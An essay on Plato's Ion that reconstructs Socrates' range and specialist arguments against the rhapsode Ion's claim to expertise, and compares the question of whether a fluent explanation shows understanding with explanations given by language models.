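# Plato's Ion and whether fluent explanation shows understanding, in rhapsodes and in language models

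## The dialogue, the rhapsode's trade and what counts as an explanation

The *Ion*, one of the shortest dialogues by the Athenian philosopher Plato, was written in the fourth century BC. It is a conversation between Socrates, Plato's teacher, and Ion of Ephesus, a prize-winning rhapsode. Rhapsodes performed epic poetry professionally and, as Plato presents the trade, also explained the poet's meaning. Ion talks fluently about Homer, but Socrates concludes that he does so without knowledge of what Homer describes. The dialogue therefore raises the question of whether a fluent explanation is evidence that the speaker understands the subject. A similar question now arises about language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which will explain almost any subject on request in good prose.

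### The conversation and its date

At the start of Plato's *Ion* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1925), Ion has just come to Athens from Epidaurus, where he took first prize in the rhapsodes' contest at the festival of Asclepius, the god of medicine. He hopes to win again at the Panathenaea, the great festival of Athens. Plato's dialogues are historical fictions, usually about real people, but Trivigno points out in *Plato's Ion* that no independent evidence about a rhapsode of this name survives.

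Scholars cite Plato by the pages of an edition that Henri Estienne, known in Latin as Stephanus, published in Geneva in 1578. Each page has a Greek column and a Latin one. The letters a to e, printed between the columns, divide the page into five parts, as Suzanne explains in *Quoting Plato*. A reference such as 530b therefore leads to the same passage in any modern edition or translation. The *Ion* runs from 530a to 542b.

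Trivigno divides the Ion into five scenes. In the first (530a–d) Socrates praises the rhapsode's art and Ion boasts of his own. In the second (531a–533d) Socrates makes the range argument, asking how Ion can be skilled in Homer and have nothing to say about Hesiod when both poets treat the same subjects. In the third (533e–536d) he gives the inspiration account, in which a power passes from the Muse to the poet, the rhapsode and the audience, like a magnet's pull through a chain of iron rings. Ion doubts that he is out of his mind when he praises Homer, so in the fourth (536e–541e) they return to the idea that he has some expertise. Socrates makes the specialist argument, that a charioteer or a doctor judges Homer's lines on driving or medicine better than a rhapsode does, and Ion retreats until he claims to be the best general in Greece. In the last scene (541e–542b) Socrates asks Ion to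 choose between having knowledge and cheating him by refusing to show it, and being divinely inspired without knowledge, and Ion chooses to be thought divine.

Ion twice offers Socrates a sample of his talk about Homer, and Socrates puts him off both times. Ion recites a few lines, but the reader never hears him explain any. The only evidence that he explains Homer well is the prize, his own word and his report that everybody else agrees.

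The dialogue is set before 412 BC. Ion says that Athens rules and commands his city, Ephesus (541c), which left Athenian control in the Ionian revolt of that year. The date of composition is much less certain. Many scholars have put the *Ion* among Plato's first works, partly because they read its allusions to foreign-born generals as topical around 394–391. Moore (1974), in *The Dating of Plato's Ion*, rejected that argument because Athens did not rule Ephesus in those years and Socrates, who is alive in the dialogue, had died in 399. Moore concluded that nothing in the text gives an absolute date. Albert Rijksbaron's 2007 edition places the work much later, near the *Republic* and the *Phaedrus*, and the Bryn Mawr Classical Review, in *Plato. Ion. Or* (2008), called the case compelling. Goethe found Ion incredibly stupid, and several nineteenth-century scholars thought the dialogue too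 poor to be Plato's at all. Most scholars now accept it as genuine, but because its date is uncertain, readers cannot simply attribute weak steps in its arguments to Plato's youth.

### What rhapsodes did

The word "rhapsode" means "song-stitcher". Rhapsodes traveled from festival to festival; the early ones played the lyre as they sang, and later ones carried a staff. Socrates describes them performing in fine clothes and golden crowns before more than twenty thousand people. Ion watches the crowd closely because he will make money if they cry and lose it if they laugh. *Homer and Plato at the Panathenaia* quotes a speech by the fourth-century orator Lycurgus, who says Athenian law required Homer's poetry, and no other poet's, to be performed at the Panathenaea. Ion's indifference to Hesiod, which Socrates finds odd, would therefore not have put him at a disadvantage there. By custom, each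 rhapsode at that contest took up the story where the last one had left off.

Beyond this the evidence is thin. González, in *The Rhapsode in Classical Athens*, admits that we have no handbook of the art, no reliable life of a famous rhapsode and little beyond anecdote about their methods. Scholars disagree about whether rhapsodes lectured on Homer, and some think Plato invented Ion the interpreter. González argues that the dialogue would have lost its point if Ion had been so unlike the rhapsodes of the day. The wording also supports him, since Socrates and Ion constantly talk of speaking "about Homer" and very seldom of singing. A further argument is that Greeks mocked rhapsodes for knowing Homer's words but missing his meaning, a failing that would hardly have shown unless they tried to explain him. This argument is weaker than it looks because the mockery comes from Xenophon, another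 follower of Socrates, who, as Trivigno notes, either drew on the *Ion* or shared a source with it.

We don't know what the explanations sounded like. González conjectures that rhapsodes at first improvised linking verses, which filled in the plot and the motives of gods and heroes, and that prose commentary gradually took over. Ion names as his rivals Metrodorus of Lampsacus, who read Homer as allegory, Stesimbrotus of Thasos and a certain Glaucon. These were commentators, so he is claiming a place among people who said what Homer meant.

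### Homer as a teacher

The claim carried weight because Greeks looked to Homer for knowledge. In an oral culture, verse was the easiest way to store information and pass it on, and it kept this role well after writing had spread. *Performance e Élenkhos no Íon de Platão* (Muniz, 2012) describes the rhapsode as representing an encyclopedic authority that covered almost every field of knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato on Rhetoric and Poetry* (2003) quotes a passage from Plato's *Republic* (606e) about admirers who say that Homer educated Greece and that people should arrange their whole lives by his poems.

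One of these admirers, Niceratus, appears in Xenophon's *Banquet*, also known as the *Symposium*, where the guests take turns naming the knowledge they are proudest of. Niceratus says that his father wanted him to become a good man and so made him memorize all of Homer, and that he can still recite the whole *Iliad* and *Odyssey*. Another guest, Antisthenes, objects that the rhapsodes know the poems too, and asks whether any tribe of men is more stupid. Socrates says this is because rhapsodes do not know the poems' inner meaning, and adds that Niceratus has paid Stesimbrotus and other critics a good deal of money for their interpretations.

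Later in the evening Niceratus claims that Homer wrote about practically everything human, so anyone who wants to learn to run a household, lead a city or command an army should come to him, since he understands all these things. Xenophon has him offer two proofs. He says he knows how to take a chariot round the turning-post, and quotes Homer's lines on it. He also says he knows from Homer that an onion goes well with drink, which the company can test at once if someone fetches an onion. Both quotations also appear in the *Ion*, where Socrates assigns the first to the charioteer and the second to the doctor. The onion is a joke, but it differs from the chariot lines in an important way, because the guests can test it at the table, while nobody asks Niceratus to show that he can drive a chariot.

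### The Greek terms and the standard at 530b–c

The Greek word for the expertise that Socrates and Ion argue over is *technē*, which translators also render as "art", "craft" or "skill". It usually means a profession with a definite subject and its own methods, such as medicine, carpentry, generalship or mathematics. Plato often uses it almost interchangeably with *epistēmē*, the ordinary word for knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Episteme and Techne* gives the example of *Ion* 532c, where Socrates tells Ion that he cannot speak about Homer with "art and knowledge". In other dialogues, Plato also expects an expert to be able to explain his work. In the *Gorgias* (465a), an expertise differs from a knack because its practitioner can say what he is providing and why it works. In the *Laws* (720b–d), a slave doctor treats by experience alone, while the doctor of free men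 explains the treatment to his patients. The *Ion* never states this requirement outright, though Socrates comes close at the end, when he complains that Ion will not even tell him what his skill covers.

Two more words describe the rhapsode's own work. *Dianoia* is the poet's thought, as opposed to his verses. *Hermēneus*, or interpreter, can mean someone who explains a message or someone who merely passes it on. Socrates later applies the word to poets who, on his account, are out of their senses while a god speaks through them.

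Both words occur in the standard that Socrates sets at 530b–c. He says that a rhapsode must learn the poet's thought as well as the lines, because he has to interpret that thought to his audience, and nobody can do this well "without knowing what the poet means". Ion agrees, and says that this part of the art has taken him the most work. Most scholars read the praise around the remark as ironic, but Ion still accepts the principle. It suits him because he thinks he interprets Homer better than anyone, and if good interpretation requires understanding, then he must understand Homer.

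By the end of the dialogue, Socrates allows that Ion speaks "fully and finely about Homer" but denies that he has any knowledge. If the standard is right, that should be impossible. One possible explanation is that the Greek word for "well", *kalōs*, also means "beautifully". Trivigno observes that Ion praises his own thoughts about Homer as beautiful and never says that they are true. A speech can be beautiful and still be wrong about its subject, so the audience may be applauding the beauty of Ion's speech while Socrates is asking whether Ion has knowledge.

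### Reciting, interpreting and judging

The standard mentions two abilities, knowing the verses and knowing the thought, and a third soon comes up in the argument. The chariot passage (537a–b, from *Iliad* 23) illustrates all three. Before a race, Nestor advises his son Antilochus to lean a little to the left, goad the right-hand horse and give it rein, and bring the left-hand horse so close to the post that the hub of the wheel seems to graze the stone.

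Ion recites from memory Nestor's advice on how to turn a chariot. To explain what it means, he would have to say that the chariot is turning left, so the horse on the right has farther to run and needs the goad and a loose rein. Judging whether the advice is good, or whether a driver who cuts the turn that close will wreck the chariot, is a separate task. Socrates asks only about this judgment, and Ion concedes that a charioteer would make it better.

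*Plato on Rhetoric and Poetry* reconstructs Socrates' reason for moving from what Homer means to whether what he says is true. Anyone who holds that Homer spoke superbly about war must be able to say what he got right, which requires knowing about war. This argument works against Ion, who insists that the other poets treat the same subjects far worse than Homer. It does not obviously work against a more modest interpreter, who claims only to explain what a poet means. A historian can explain what an ancient remedy was and how people took it without knowing whether it cured anyone.

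Still, the two abilities are hard to separate completely. Socrates also cites a line in which a goddess sinks through the sea like a fishing weight attached to a piece of horn (538d). He says the fisherman should judge both what Homer means and whether Homer is right. Here Socrates has a point about meaning too, since a reader who knows nothing about fishing tackle cannot say what the horn is for. How much one must know about a subject to explain a text about it seems to vary from passage to passage, and the dialogue gives no general rule.

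### Language models and two kinds of explanation

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every token, a word or piece of a word, that might come next. Developers first train it on an enormous quantity of writing. At each point in the text, the training program slightly adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable. Developers then train the model on examples of good answers, and use scores from people, other models or automatic checks to make high-scoring answers more likely. To produce any text, whether an explanation, a poem or a recipe, the software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the function again on the longer text. Many current models generate a long stretch of working in this way before the answer.

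People ask language models for two kinds of explanation. A subject explanation is about something in the world, such as why a medicine works or how a rhyme scheme goes. A self-explanation is a speaker's account of how it reached its answer. Someone might ask a model why a certain drug lowers blood pressure, and then ask how it arrived at that reply. The first response is right if it fits the facts about the drug. The second is a faithful explanation only if it correctly reports what produced the reply, which can't be checked in a medical textbook.

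Ion faces requests of both kinds. His profession is to give subject explanations, of Homer and of what Homer describes. But at 532b–c he asks Socrates about his own behaviour, wondering why he dozes off when people discuss other poets but wakes up with plenty to say when someone mentions Homer. Ion cannot answer, and Socrates offers the inspiration account as an answer for him. For the expert in the *Gorgias*, the two kinds of explanation coincide, because the doctor's explanation of why a treatment works is also his reason for choosing it. They need not coincide for other speakers. A person can reach a correct diagnosis on a hunch and find the textbook reason afterwards.

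Philosophers also define understanding in several ways. Some require a grasp of causes, others conscious experience, and Plato often requires the ability to give an account. But to ask whether a good explanation is evidence of understanding, we need a definition that doesn't already count explaining as understanding. A working definition is the ability to use, extend and correct what one explains. Someone who understands Nestor's advice in this sense could drive a chariot round the post or direct another driver, work out what changes when the course turns to the right, and notice the mistake if a copyist had written that Antilochus should goad the left-hand horse.

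## Socrates' case that Ion speaks well without knowledge

Socrates gets Ion to agree on what an expert in any field can do, then compares that with what Ion admits about himself. He never asks Ion to drive a chariot or find a mistake in a copy of Homer. He makes two such arguments. The range argument (531a–533c) starts from what Ion cannot do outside Homer, and the specialist argument (536e–541e) from what he cannot do inside Homer. Baltzly (1992), in *Plato and the New Rhapsody*, says that Socrates first objects that real knowledge would extend further than Ion's does, and then challenges him on the subject he claims as his own.

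### The range argument

Socrates opens with what he calls a little question. Is Ion skilled only in Homer, or also in Hesiod, who wrote long poems about the gods and about farming, and Archilochus, who wrote short and often abusive personal verse? Only in Homer, says Ion, and that is quite enough (531a). In its strongest form, the argument that follows has five steps:

1. A person with expertise in a subject can judge everyone who speaks on it, the bad speakers as well as the good (531d–532a).
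2. Homer and the other poets speak on many of the same subjects (531c–d).
3. So if Ion speaks about Homer by expertise in Homer's subjects, he can also judge what the other poets say about them (532b).
4. Ion has nothing of value to say about any other poet (532b–c).
5. So Ion does not speak about Homer by expertise in those subjects (532c).

The reasoning is valid, so Ion can escape only by denying one of the three premises, which are steps 1, 2 and 4.

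Socrates supports step 1 with the cases of number and diet. When several people talk about number, the person who can pick out the best speaker can also pick out the bad ones, because he knows arithmetic. A doctor can do the same when several people talk about wholesome food. Suppose one person says that 17 times 24 is 408 and another says it is 398. Anyone who works out that the first answer is right also knows that the second is wrong.

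The example of diet is less clear. Duvoisin (2009), in *Art and Inspiration in Plato's Ion*, objects that the two skills do not work alike, because a doctor may know which treatments usually help without knowing why. That is true, but step 1 requires only that knowledge of a subject lets a person judge more than one speaker. We would expect a doctor who can judge one colleague's advice on diet to be able to judge other people's too.

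Someone might also pick out the good speaker without any knowledge. A child who has heard that the answer to an arithmetic problem is 408 will choose correctly this time, but won't know whom to choose when the numbers change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that Socrates means someone who picks out the good speaker knowledgeably (531e). Ion could say that he recognizes Homer's excellence in some other way, but then he would give up his claim to expertise, which is all Socrates wants from him here.

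### From diet to painting

Ion is puzzled by this result and asks why he dozes off when people discuss other poets. Socrates answers with examples from other arts (532e–533c). Ion says he has never met anyone who could point out what the painter Polygnotus did well and badly but who dozed off in front of other painters' work. Nor has he met a critic of sculpture who could discuss only one sculptor, such as Daedalus, Epeius or Theodorus of Samos. Socrates extends the point to the flute, the lyre, singing and rhapsody. He jokingly supposes that nobody can explain the art of Phemius, the bard in the *Odyssey*, yet have nothing to say about what Ion of Ephesus does well and badly.

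The examples of painting and sculpture change what Ion should know. The arithmetician and the doctor know the subject that the speakers are discussing, number or diet, so by analogy Ion should know about war and the gods. But a critic of Polygnotus knows painting, and he can judge the drawing and color of a battle scene without knowing how to fight. By that analogy, Ion should know how poems are made. Socrates moves from the first kind of knowledge to the second by getting Ion to agree that there is an art of poetry "as a whole" (532c).

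This gives Socrates a second version of the argument that doesn't require the poets to share a subject. If Ion judged Homer by expertise in poetry, he could judge Hesiod's poetry too, whatever its subject. In both versions, Ion's silence about the other poets is evidence that he lacks expertise.

Aikin (2017), in *Methodological and Metaphilosophical Lessons in Plato's Ion*, finds a further requirement in these examples, that an expert must apply the rules of a field consistently across a broad range of cases and also be able to state those rules. The text supports the need for breadth better than the need to state rules. Socrates asks only for someone who can point out and expound what artists did well or badly, and a good critic might do that without a theory of painting.

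### Testing the range argument

To show that all poets share one subject, Socrates lists war, the dealings of people with one another, the dealings of the gods, events in the heavens and the underworld, and the origins of gods and heroes (531c). The list is so general that almost any two poets will overlap on it. Ion resists a little, saying that the other poets treat these things, but not in the way Homer does (531d). Socrates asks whether they do it worse, and Ion says far worse. Lowenstam (1993), in *Is Literary Criticism an Illegitimate Discipline?*, points out that Ion's first answer need not have been about quality. Ion could have meant that Homer emphasizes the story while Hesiod teaches a lesson.

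This objection need not defeat the argument, because one shared subject is enough. Ion accepts that Homer and Hesiod both speak about divination (531b). If he knows enough about it to say that Homer is right, he should also have something to say about Hesiod's lines on it.

The breadth of the subject causes more trouble. Baltzly observes that Socrates treats everything the poets discuss as if it belonged to a single expertise, like mathematics. But nobody is an expert in war, the gods and the underworld all at once. The argument therefore works better if we apply it to one subject at a time. The conclusion is then that Ion does not speak about Homer by expertise on any subject the poets share. This follows only if he is silent about the other poets on every shared subject, as he says he is.

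Duvoisin also doubts that any art is a whole. Was poetry a whole before anyone had written a tragedy? Was geometry a whole before anyone discovered incommensurable lengths, whose relative size cannot be expressed as a ratio of two whole numbers? If a whole art includes what nobody has yet discovered, nobody has ever possessed one. Ordinary experts also have gaps. A scholar who knows Greek painting well may be unsure about Egyptian reliefs.

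These points refute the claim that an expert can judge everyone in the field. A more modest principle is that expertise in one body of work brings some ability with similar work, and less as the similarity decreases. Ion fails by this standard too. Hesiod composed in the same meter as Homer and wrote about many of the same gods, yet Ion apparently has no ability to discuss him.

Ion says not only that he dozes when people discuss poets other than Homer, but also that he is "unable to offer any remark at all of any value" (532b–c). He later adds that he does not speak well about the others (533c). The dozing alone would not show inability, because a bored person may still be able to speak well, and Trivigno takes Ion to be claiming that discussions of other poets bore him.

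The weakness here is that Socrates relies only on Ion's word that he has nothing to say about other poets. He never tests this by, for example, reciting ten lines of Hesiod and asking what is wrong with them. Ion has also said that he would explain Homer and Hesiod equally well wherever they say the same thing (531a–b), which is hard to reconcile with having nothing to say about Hesiod. Perhaps Ion has never studied Hesiod. That would explain a slow start, but a trained critic can usually find something to say about an unfamiliar painter after a few minutes of looking.

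Boredom is a poor defense for Ion because he ranks the poets. As Aikin reconstructs the reasoning, anyone who judges one speaker better than another must know the subject and what both speakers said. Ion says that Hesiod is far worse than Homer. If he dozes through every discussion of Hesiod, he has no basis for that judgment, and if he does have a basis, he can tell Socrates what Hesiod got wrong. This objection would not apply if he had claimed only that Homer was good.

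Someone could rank poets without knowing their subjects by taking Homer as the standard and marking the others down wherever they differ. Lowenstam reports that the scholar Nickolas Pappas holds that Ion draws all his knowledge from Homer and rejects every other source. A person like that could be sure that Hesiod was worse and still have nothing useful to say about him, and he would have no way to check whether Homer was right.

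If the premises hold, Ion's success with Homer does not come from expertise in Homer's subjects or in poetry. It doesn't follow that his remarks about Homer are false, and nothing follows about a rhapsode who can talk equally well about Hesiod. Ion cannot fault the argument, but he still insists that he speaks about Homer better than anyone (533c). Socrates offers inspiration as the explanation for Ion's ability, and when Ion doubts it, Socrates begins a different argument.

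### The specialist argument

Socrates now asks which things in Homer Ion speaks well about. All of them without exception, says Ion (536e). The argument against him depends on a principle about how skills, or fields of expertise, differ from one another:

1. Each skill is the power to know a particular business (537c).
2. Skills differ when one is knowledge of one kind of thing and another is knowledge of another kind (537d–e).
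3. So what people know by one skill they cannot know by a different one (537c–538a).
4. A person who lacks a skill cannot properly judge the words or works that belong to it (538a).
5. The rhapsode's skill differs from those of the charioteer, the doctor, the fisherman and the seer (538b–539e).
6. So the rhapsode's skill does not equip him to judge Homer's lines on driving, medicine, fishing or divination (538b–540a).
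7. Practically every passage in Homer belongs to some other skill in this way (540a–b).
8. So there is practically nothing in Homer that a rhapsode can judge by a skill of his own.

Socrates states the last two steps less directly than this. He says that the exceptions Ion has granted cover practically all the other skills, then challenges Ion to name what remains.

Socrates uses five passages as evidence for step 6. Landry, in *Inspiration and Τέχνη*, reads each in its context in Homer and argues that none fits Socrates' purpose well. Nestor's advice about the turning-post is the least vulnerable to this objection. Landry points out that Antilochus has slower horses than his rivals and that Nestor keeps urging him to use *mētis*, or cunning, so the speech is about more than technique. But a charioteer is still the right person to judge whether a cunning maneuver would work.

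In the medical passage (538c), the Greek doctor Machaon has been wounded in battle. Hecamede, Nestor's captive servant, makes him a drink by grating goat's cheese over Pramnian wine, and serves it with an onion. Landry notes that Hecamede is not a doctor, though her patient is. Machaon is also the son of Asclepius, the god at whose festival Ion has just won his prize. Baltzly sees no reason to think that Homer was recommending the drink for wounds, and says that a reader who criticized the *Iliad* for bad medical advice would have missed the point. Even so, a doctor can judge better than Ion whether cheese and wine would help a wounded man, because that is a question about medicine.

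The lead weight (538d) is part of the simile describing Iris, the gods' messenger, as she sinks through the sea to find another goddess, Thetis. A fisherman could explain the piece of horn, which Aristotle took for a sheath that stopped fish from biting through the line. But Landry objects that a fisherman has no special authority on whether a sinking weight is a good image for a goddess in a hurry.

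Socrates says that two passages in Homer are for a seer to judge (538e–539d). In the *Odyssey*, the seer Theoclymenus tells Penelope's suitors that he sees their faces shrouded in night and the porch full of ghosts. In the *Iliad*, an eagle carrying a live snake flies past the Trojans as they are about to attack, and the snake bites the eagle, which drops it among them. Duvoisin doubts that a seer could tell us anything important about either passage, since the reader can see that the suitors are doomed, and every Trojan except Hector understands the eagle. Landry adds that Polydamas, who interprets the eagle, is a soldier whom Homer never credits with a seer's training. Socrates does have some support, because Polydamas ends his speech by saying that a seer would read the sign the same way (*Iliad* 12.228–229). Polydamas seems to think that seers set the standard, even if he can interpret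 this sign without one.

A seer is an odd choice of expert, because a few pages earlier, in his account of inspiration, Socrates said that a god takes away the minds of seers and poets before speaking through them (534c–d). Landry suggests that Theoclymenus is a different kind of seer, who has a vision, keeps his wits and explains what he saw. Socrates doesn't draw that distinction, and without it the seer, one of his four experts, has no more expertise than Socrates allows Ion.

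Scholars disagree about whether Socrates is testing the right ability. Duvoisin complains that Socrates first praises the rhapsode for knowing the poet's thought, then examines him on whether the poet's descriptions are accurate. Carlotta Capuccino replies in *Plato and the Poets*, edited by Destrée and Herrmann (2011), that the topic was truth from the start. On Capuccino's reading, the skill Socrates asks about at 531a includes knowing how a general must act in war, for example, and has nothing to do with settling what Homer's verses mean. This reading makes the argument more consistent, and it is fair to Ion, who has said that Homer speaks better than anyone about these subjects. But it doesn't fit the passage about the lead weight, where Socrates asks about meaning as well as truth. Ion could also reply that interpreting literature is a subject in its own right, but he never does.

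### Can two skills know the same thing?

The weakest part of the specialist argument is step 3, the claim that people cannot know by one skill what they know by another. Ion agrees that two skills are different when the sets of things people know by them are different. Socrates then proceeds as if those sets had no members in common, which is a much stronger claim. Different sets can overlap, as {1, 2, 3} and {3, 4, 5} do.

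Physics and engineering are also different skills that share some knowledge. A physicist and an engineer may both know how far a given steel beam will bend under a given load. The physicist can explain the bending by the forces between atoms, and the engineer can use the figure to choose a beam for a bridge. Lowenstam lists Delcourt, Roussel and Bloom among the scholars who call it fallacious to claim that no two skills overlap, and Lowenstam's own article is subtitled "A Fallacious Argument in Plato's *Ion*". Baltzly adds that skills can differ by something other than their subject matter, and that Plato distinguishes them in other ways elsewhere.

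Socrates could reply by building on his remark about fingers (537e). He and Ion both know that he has five fingers, and they know it by the same skill, counting. Similarly, he could say that engineers learn physics as part of their training, and that the engineer knows by physics how far the beam will bend. On this view, one person can have several skills, but each piece of knowledge belongs to only one skill.

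That rescues step 3 but weakens Socrates' conclusion. If an engineer can know some physics, a rhapsode can know some charioteering. A rhapsode who had grown up in a racing stable, for example, might be an excellent judge of Nestor's advice. Socrates has then shown only that the rhapsode does not know charioteering by being a rhapsode. He accepts this when he says that a man who both rode horses and played the lyre would judge horses by his skill as a horseman (540d–e).

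A sounder version of the argument leaves out step 3. To judge whether Nestor's advice is good, a person needs to know about driving. Ion has learned Homer's lines and thought hard about them, but this has not taught him to drive, and he claims no other source of the knowledge. This version is compatible with any amount of overlap between skills. It also requires little further agreement from Ion, who has already conceded that a charioteer would judge the lines better. To answer it, someone would have to show that studying Homer teaches people to drive chariots, as Niceratus supposed in Xenophon's *Banquet*.

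Step 4 creates a problem for Socrates himself. He is not a rhapsode, so if only people with a skill can judge its words and works, he seems to be in no position to judge Ion. Baltzly makes this objection and argues that a principle assigning every subject to some specialist would leave Socrates without a craft too. Aikin raises a similar problem about the range argument. Socrates thinks Athens suits him better than any other city, but according to Plato's *Crito* he has never left it except on military service, so he has hardly compared it with others.

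Aikin answers that a philosopher has second-order knowledge, which means knowing how fields of expertise work without knowing the facts in each. This fairly describes what Socrates does in the *Ion*, where he asks who should judge the wounded man's drink but offers no opinion on the drink. But if a philosopher can know something about medicine and fishing without practicing either, Ion can reasonably ask why a rhapsode can't.

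### Ion's retreat to generalship

Socrates picks out passages for the doctor, the fisherman and the seer, then asks Ion which ones belong to the rhapsode. Ion says that all of them do (539e). Socrates remarks that forgetfulness does not suit a rhapsode, and reminds him that he agreed that different skills involve knowledge of different things. Ion then claims everything for the rhapsode except the passages they have discussed. But those passages stand for practically all the other skills, so Socrates asks again what is left (540a–b).

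Ion's best answer is that a rhapsode knows what a man should say, or a woman, a slave, a free man, a subject or a ruler (540b). Socrates tests this with specific cases. He asks whether a rhapsode would know best what a ruler should say when commanding a ship in a storm or when in charge of a sick man. He then asks the same about a slave who is a cowherd calming his cattle and a woman who is a spinner talking about wool. Each time, Ion admits that the pilot, the doctor, the cowherd or the spinner would know better (540b–c).

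Baltzly objects that Ion was talking about people's places in society, and Socrates replaced these with technical instructions given on the job. What a doctor should do for a dying patient who wants to end his life is not obviously a medical matter. A general could learn nothing about deploying troops from Sophocles' play *Antigone*, but he might learn something about how to treat a brave subordinate who disagrees with him. Homer has many such scenes. Near the end of the *Iliad*, old King Priam begs Achilles for the body of his son Hector, whom Achilles has killed. Pilots and spinners have no special knowledge of what a father should say there. Ion performs this scene but doesn't think to mention it.

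But when Socrates asks whether a rhapsode will know what a general should say to encourage his men, Ion says yes (540d). Duvoisin thinks this claim is not far-fetched. An officer who is good at strategy may have no idea how to talk to frightened soldiers, and Ion may well have picked up something about it from Homer. So far, Ion has claimed to know only what a general should say.

Socrates asks whether the rhapsode's skill is the same as the general's. Ion replies that he would know what a general ought to say. Socrates suggests that Ion may also be good at generalship, gives the example of a man who both rides and plays the lyre, and asks which skill Ion uses to judge military matters. Ion says that he sees no difference and that the two skills are one (540e–541a). He could have answered that he judges the speeches as a rhapsode and leaves the tactics to others.

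If the rhapsode's skill and the general's skill are the same, then every good rhapsode is a good general and every good general is a good rhapsode. Ion accepts the first half and rejects the second (541a), which contradicts his claim that the skills are the same.

Plato gives Ion no reason for this. Aikin suggests that Ion regards generalship as part of rhapsody. In the notation above, K(rhapsode) would contain all of K(general) and more. Every good rhapsode would then know how to command, while a general might know nothing of the rest. This view is coherent, and it suits a man who believes that Homer covers everything. But Ion said that the two arts are the same, and this view makes generalship only a part of rhapsody.

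A simpler explanation for why Ion refuses to call a good general a good rhapsode may be that he knows most generals could not recite Homer to twenty thousand people and make them cry. By refusing, he implies that a rhapsode can do something a general cannot. Socrates has been asking him since 539d what a rhapsode knows that others do not, and here Ion comes close to an answer without noticing it.

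Socrates suggests that Ion, as the best rhapsode in Greece, must also be the best general. Ion agrees and credits his study of Homer (541b). Socrates asks why he recites instead of commanding. Ion answers that his city, Ephesus, is under Athenian command and does not need a general, and that Athens and Sparta would not choose a foreigner like him. Socrates names three foreigners whom the Athenians did choose, Apollodorus of Cyzicus, Phanosthenes of Andros and Heracleides of Clazomenae (541c–d).

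This last argument is weak. Baltzly calls it dubious to assume that cities would employ rhapsodes as generals if rhapsodes were competent, and a city might overlook an able man for other reasons. Aikin's reconstruction includes the premise that Ion's own city needs a general, but Ion denies this, so Socrates has to rely on the Athenians' willingness to hire foreigners. Socrates is still right to put the burden of proof on Ion, because generals show their skill in war and Ion has never commanded anyone. Socrates complains that Ion keeps changing shape like the sea god Proteus, and leaves him to choose between being called "dishonest" and "divine".

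### Ion's expertise or every rhapsode's?

Scholars disagree about how much each argument shows. Trivigno holds that Socrates uses the range argument to deny expertise only to Ion, and the more general specialist argument to conclude that rhapsody cannot be an expertise at all. Pappas, whom Trivigno names as an opponent, considers the range argument more general and stronger.

The text gives Trivigno good support. The range argument relies on Ion's silence about other poets, and while making it Socrates lists rhapsody beside painting and sculpture as something a competent critic can judge (533b–c). The specialist argument relies on the nature of the rhapsode's skill. Socrates says that neither the rhapsode's art nor the rhapsode will know everything (540a), and he would say so of any rhapsode. However, the principle behind the range argument applies to every skill, so it would count against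 anyone who could discuss only one author or artist. The specialist argument also depends on Ion's answers, and a cleverer rhapsode might have given better ones.

The two arguments are also hard to reconcile. In the range argument, Socrates gets Ion to agree that there is an art of poetry which covers all the poets. In the specialist argument, he assigns nearly every passage of poetry to some other skill, which would leave almost nothing for an art of poetry to cover. He may have been granting the art of poetry only for the sake of argument. Even if there is such an art, Ion has shown no sign of having it.

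The specialist argument supports a narrower conclusion about all rhapsodes than the one Trivigno draws. It shows that being a rhapsode does not make a person an expert in driving, medicine or fishing. To show that rhapsodes have no expertise at all, Socrates would need every passage in Homer to fall under some other expertise, and he claims only that practically all of them do. Baltzly concludes that Plato denied a craft to Ion and the other rhapsodes of the time but left room for a genuine craft of rhapsody. G. R. F. Ferrari, in a passage Lowenstam quotes, goes further and holds that Socrates never denies that rhapsody is an art, only that rhapsodes speak with art and understanding. Lowenstam finds this hard to accept for the interpretive part of the work, since it is unclear how criticism could be an art without expertise.

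Ion could have claimed a very small part of Homer as his to judge without taking back anything he had agreed to. The *Odyssey* describes two bards at work, Phemius in Ithaca and Demodocus among the Phaeacians. The scholar Kenneth Dorter wrote that Homer has no passages about rhapsodes for Ion to choose, but Lowenstam replies that Plato counts these bards as rhapsodes, and Socrates has already called Phemius "the rhapsode of Ithaca" (533c). By Socrates' own rule, a rhapsode is the best judge of whether Homer describes rhapsodes' performances correctly.

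## The case that a performer has an expertise of his own

Ion could have claimed expertise in far more than Homer's few scenes about bards. When he answered that every passage in Homer belongs to the rhapsode, he could have explained that he meant certain questions about each passage: what the words mean, why they come at this point in the story, whether they suit the character speaking, and how a performer should say them so that a crowd of thousands will listen.

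Two experts can study different things in the same piece of writing. When a doctor's prescription is examined, a pharmacist can tell whether the dose is safe, and a handwriting examiner can tell whether the doctor wrote it. Ion could therefore accept that skills differ by their subject matter and still claim an expertise of his own, because how Homer builds a speech about horses is a different subject from how to handle horses.

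### What a rhapsode could know

In Book 23 of the *Iliad*, Nestor tells his son Antilochus at length how to take the turn around the post, but Homer never describes Antilochus taking it. The story jumps to the last stretch of the race, where Antilochus overtakes Menelaus by crowding him at a narrow place in the track, and Menelaus accuses him of cheating. Racing experience cannot explain why Homer includes so much advice about the turn and then leaves the turn out. One possible explanation is that the real lesson is the cunning Nestor keeps urging, and that Antilochus applies it in a way his father never mentioned. A charioteer would have to know the rest of Book 23 to judge this explanation.

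The wounded man's drink is another example. Socrates introduces the lines by saying that Homer's words are "something like this" (538c), and a note in Lamb's translation of Plato confirms that the quotation is inaccurate. In the *Iliad* the onion appears about ten lines before the cheese, in a bronze basket, and Hecamede finishes the drink by sprinkling barley on it. A man who knows Homer by heart should notice the difference at once, while a doctor has no professional reason to. Ion lets it pass, perhaps out of politeness.

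Some Greeks thought of skill with poetry as an accomplishment in itself. Trivigno quotes a passage from Plato's *Protagoras* in which Protagoras, a famous traveling teacher, calls being clever about poetry the greatest part of a man's education. He says this includes understanding the poets' words, knowing when a poem is correctly composed, analyzing it and answering questions about it. None of this requires knowing how to drive a chariot, though Ion does not do well at answering questions.

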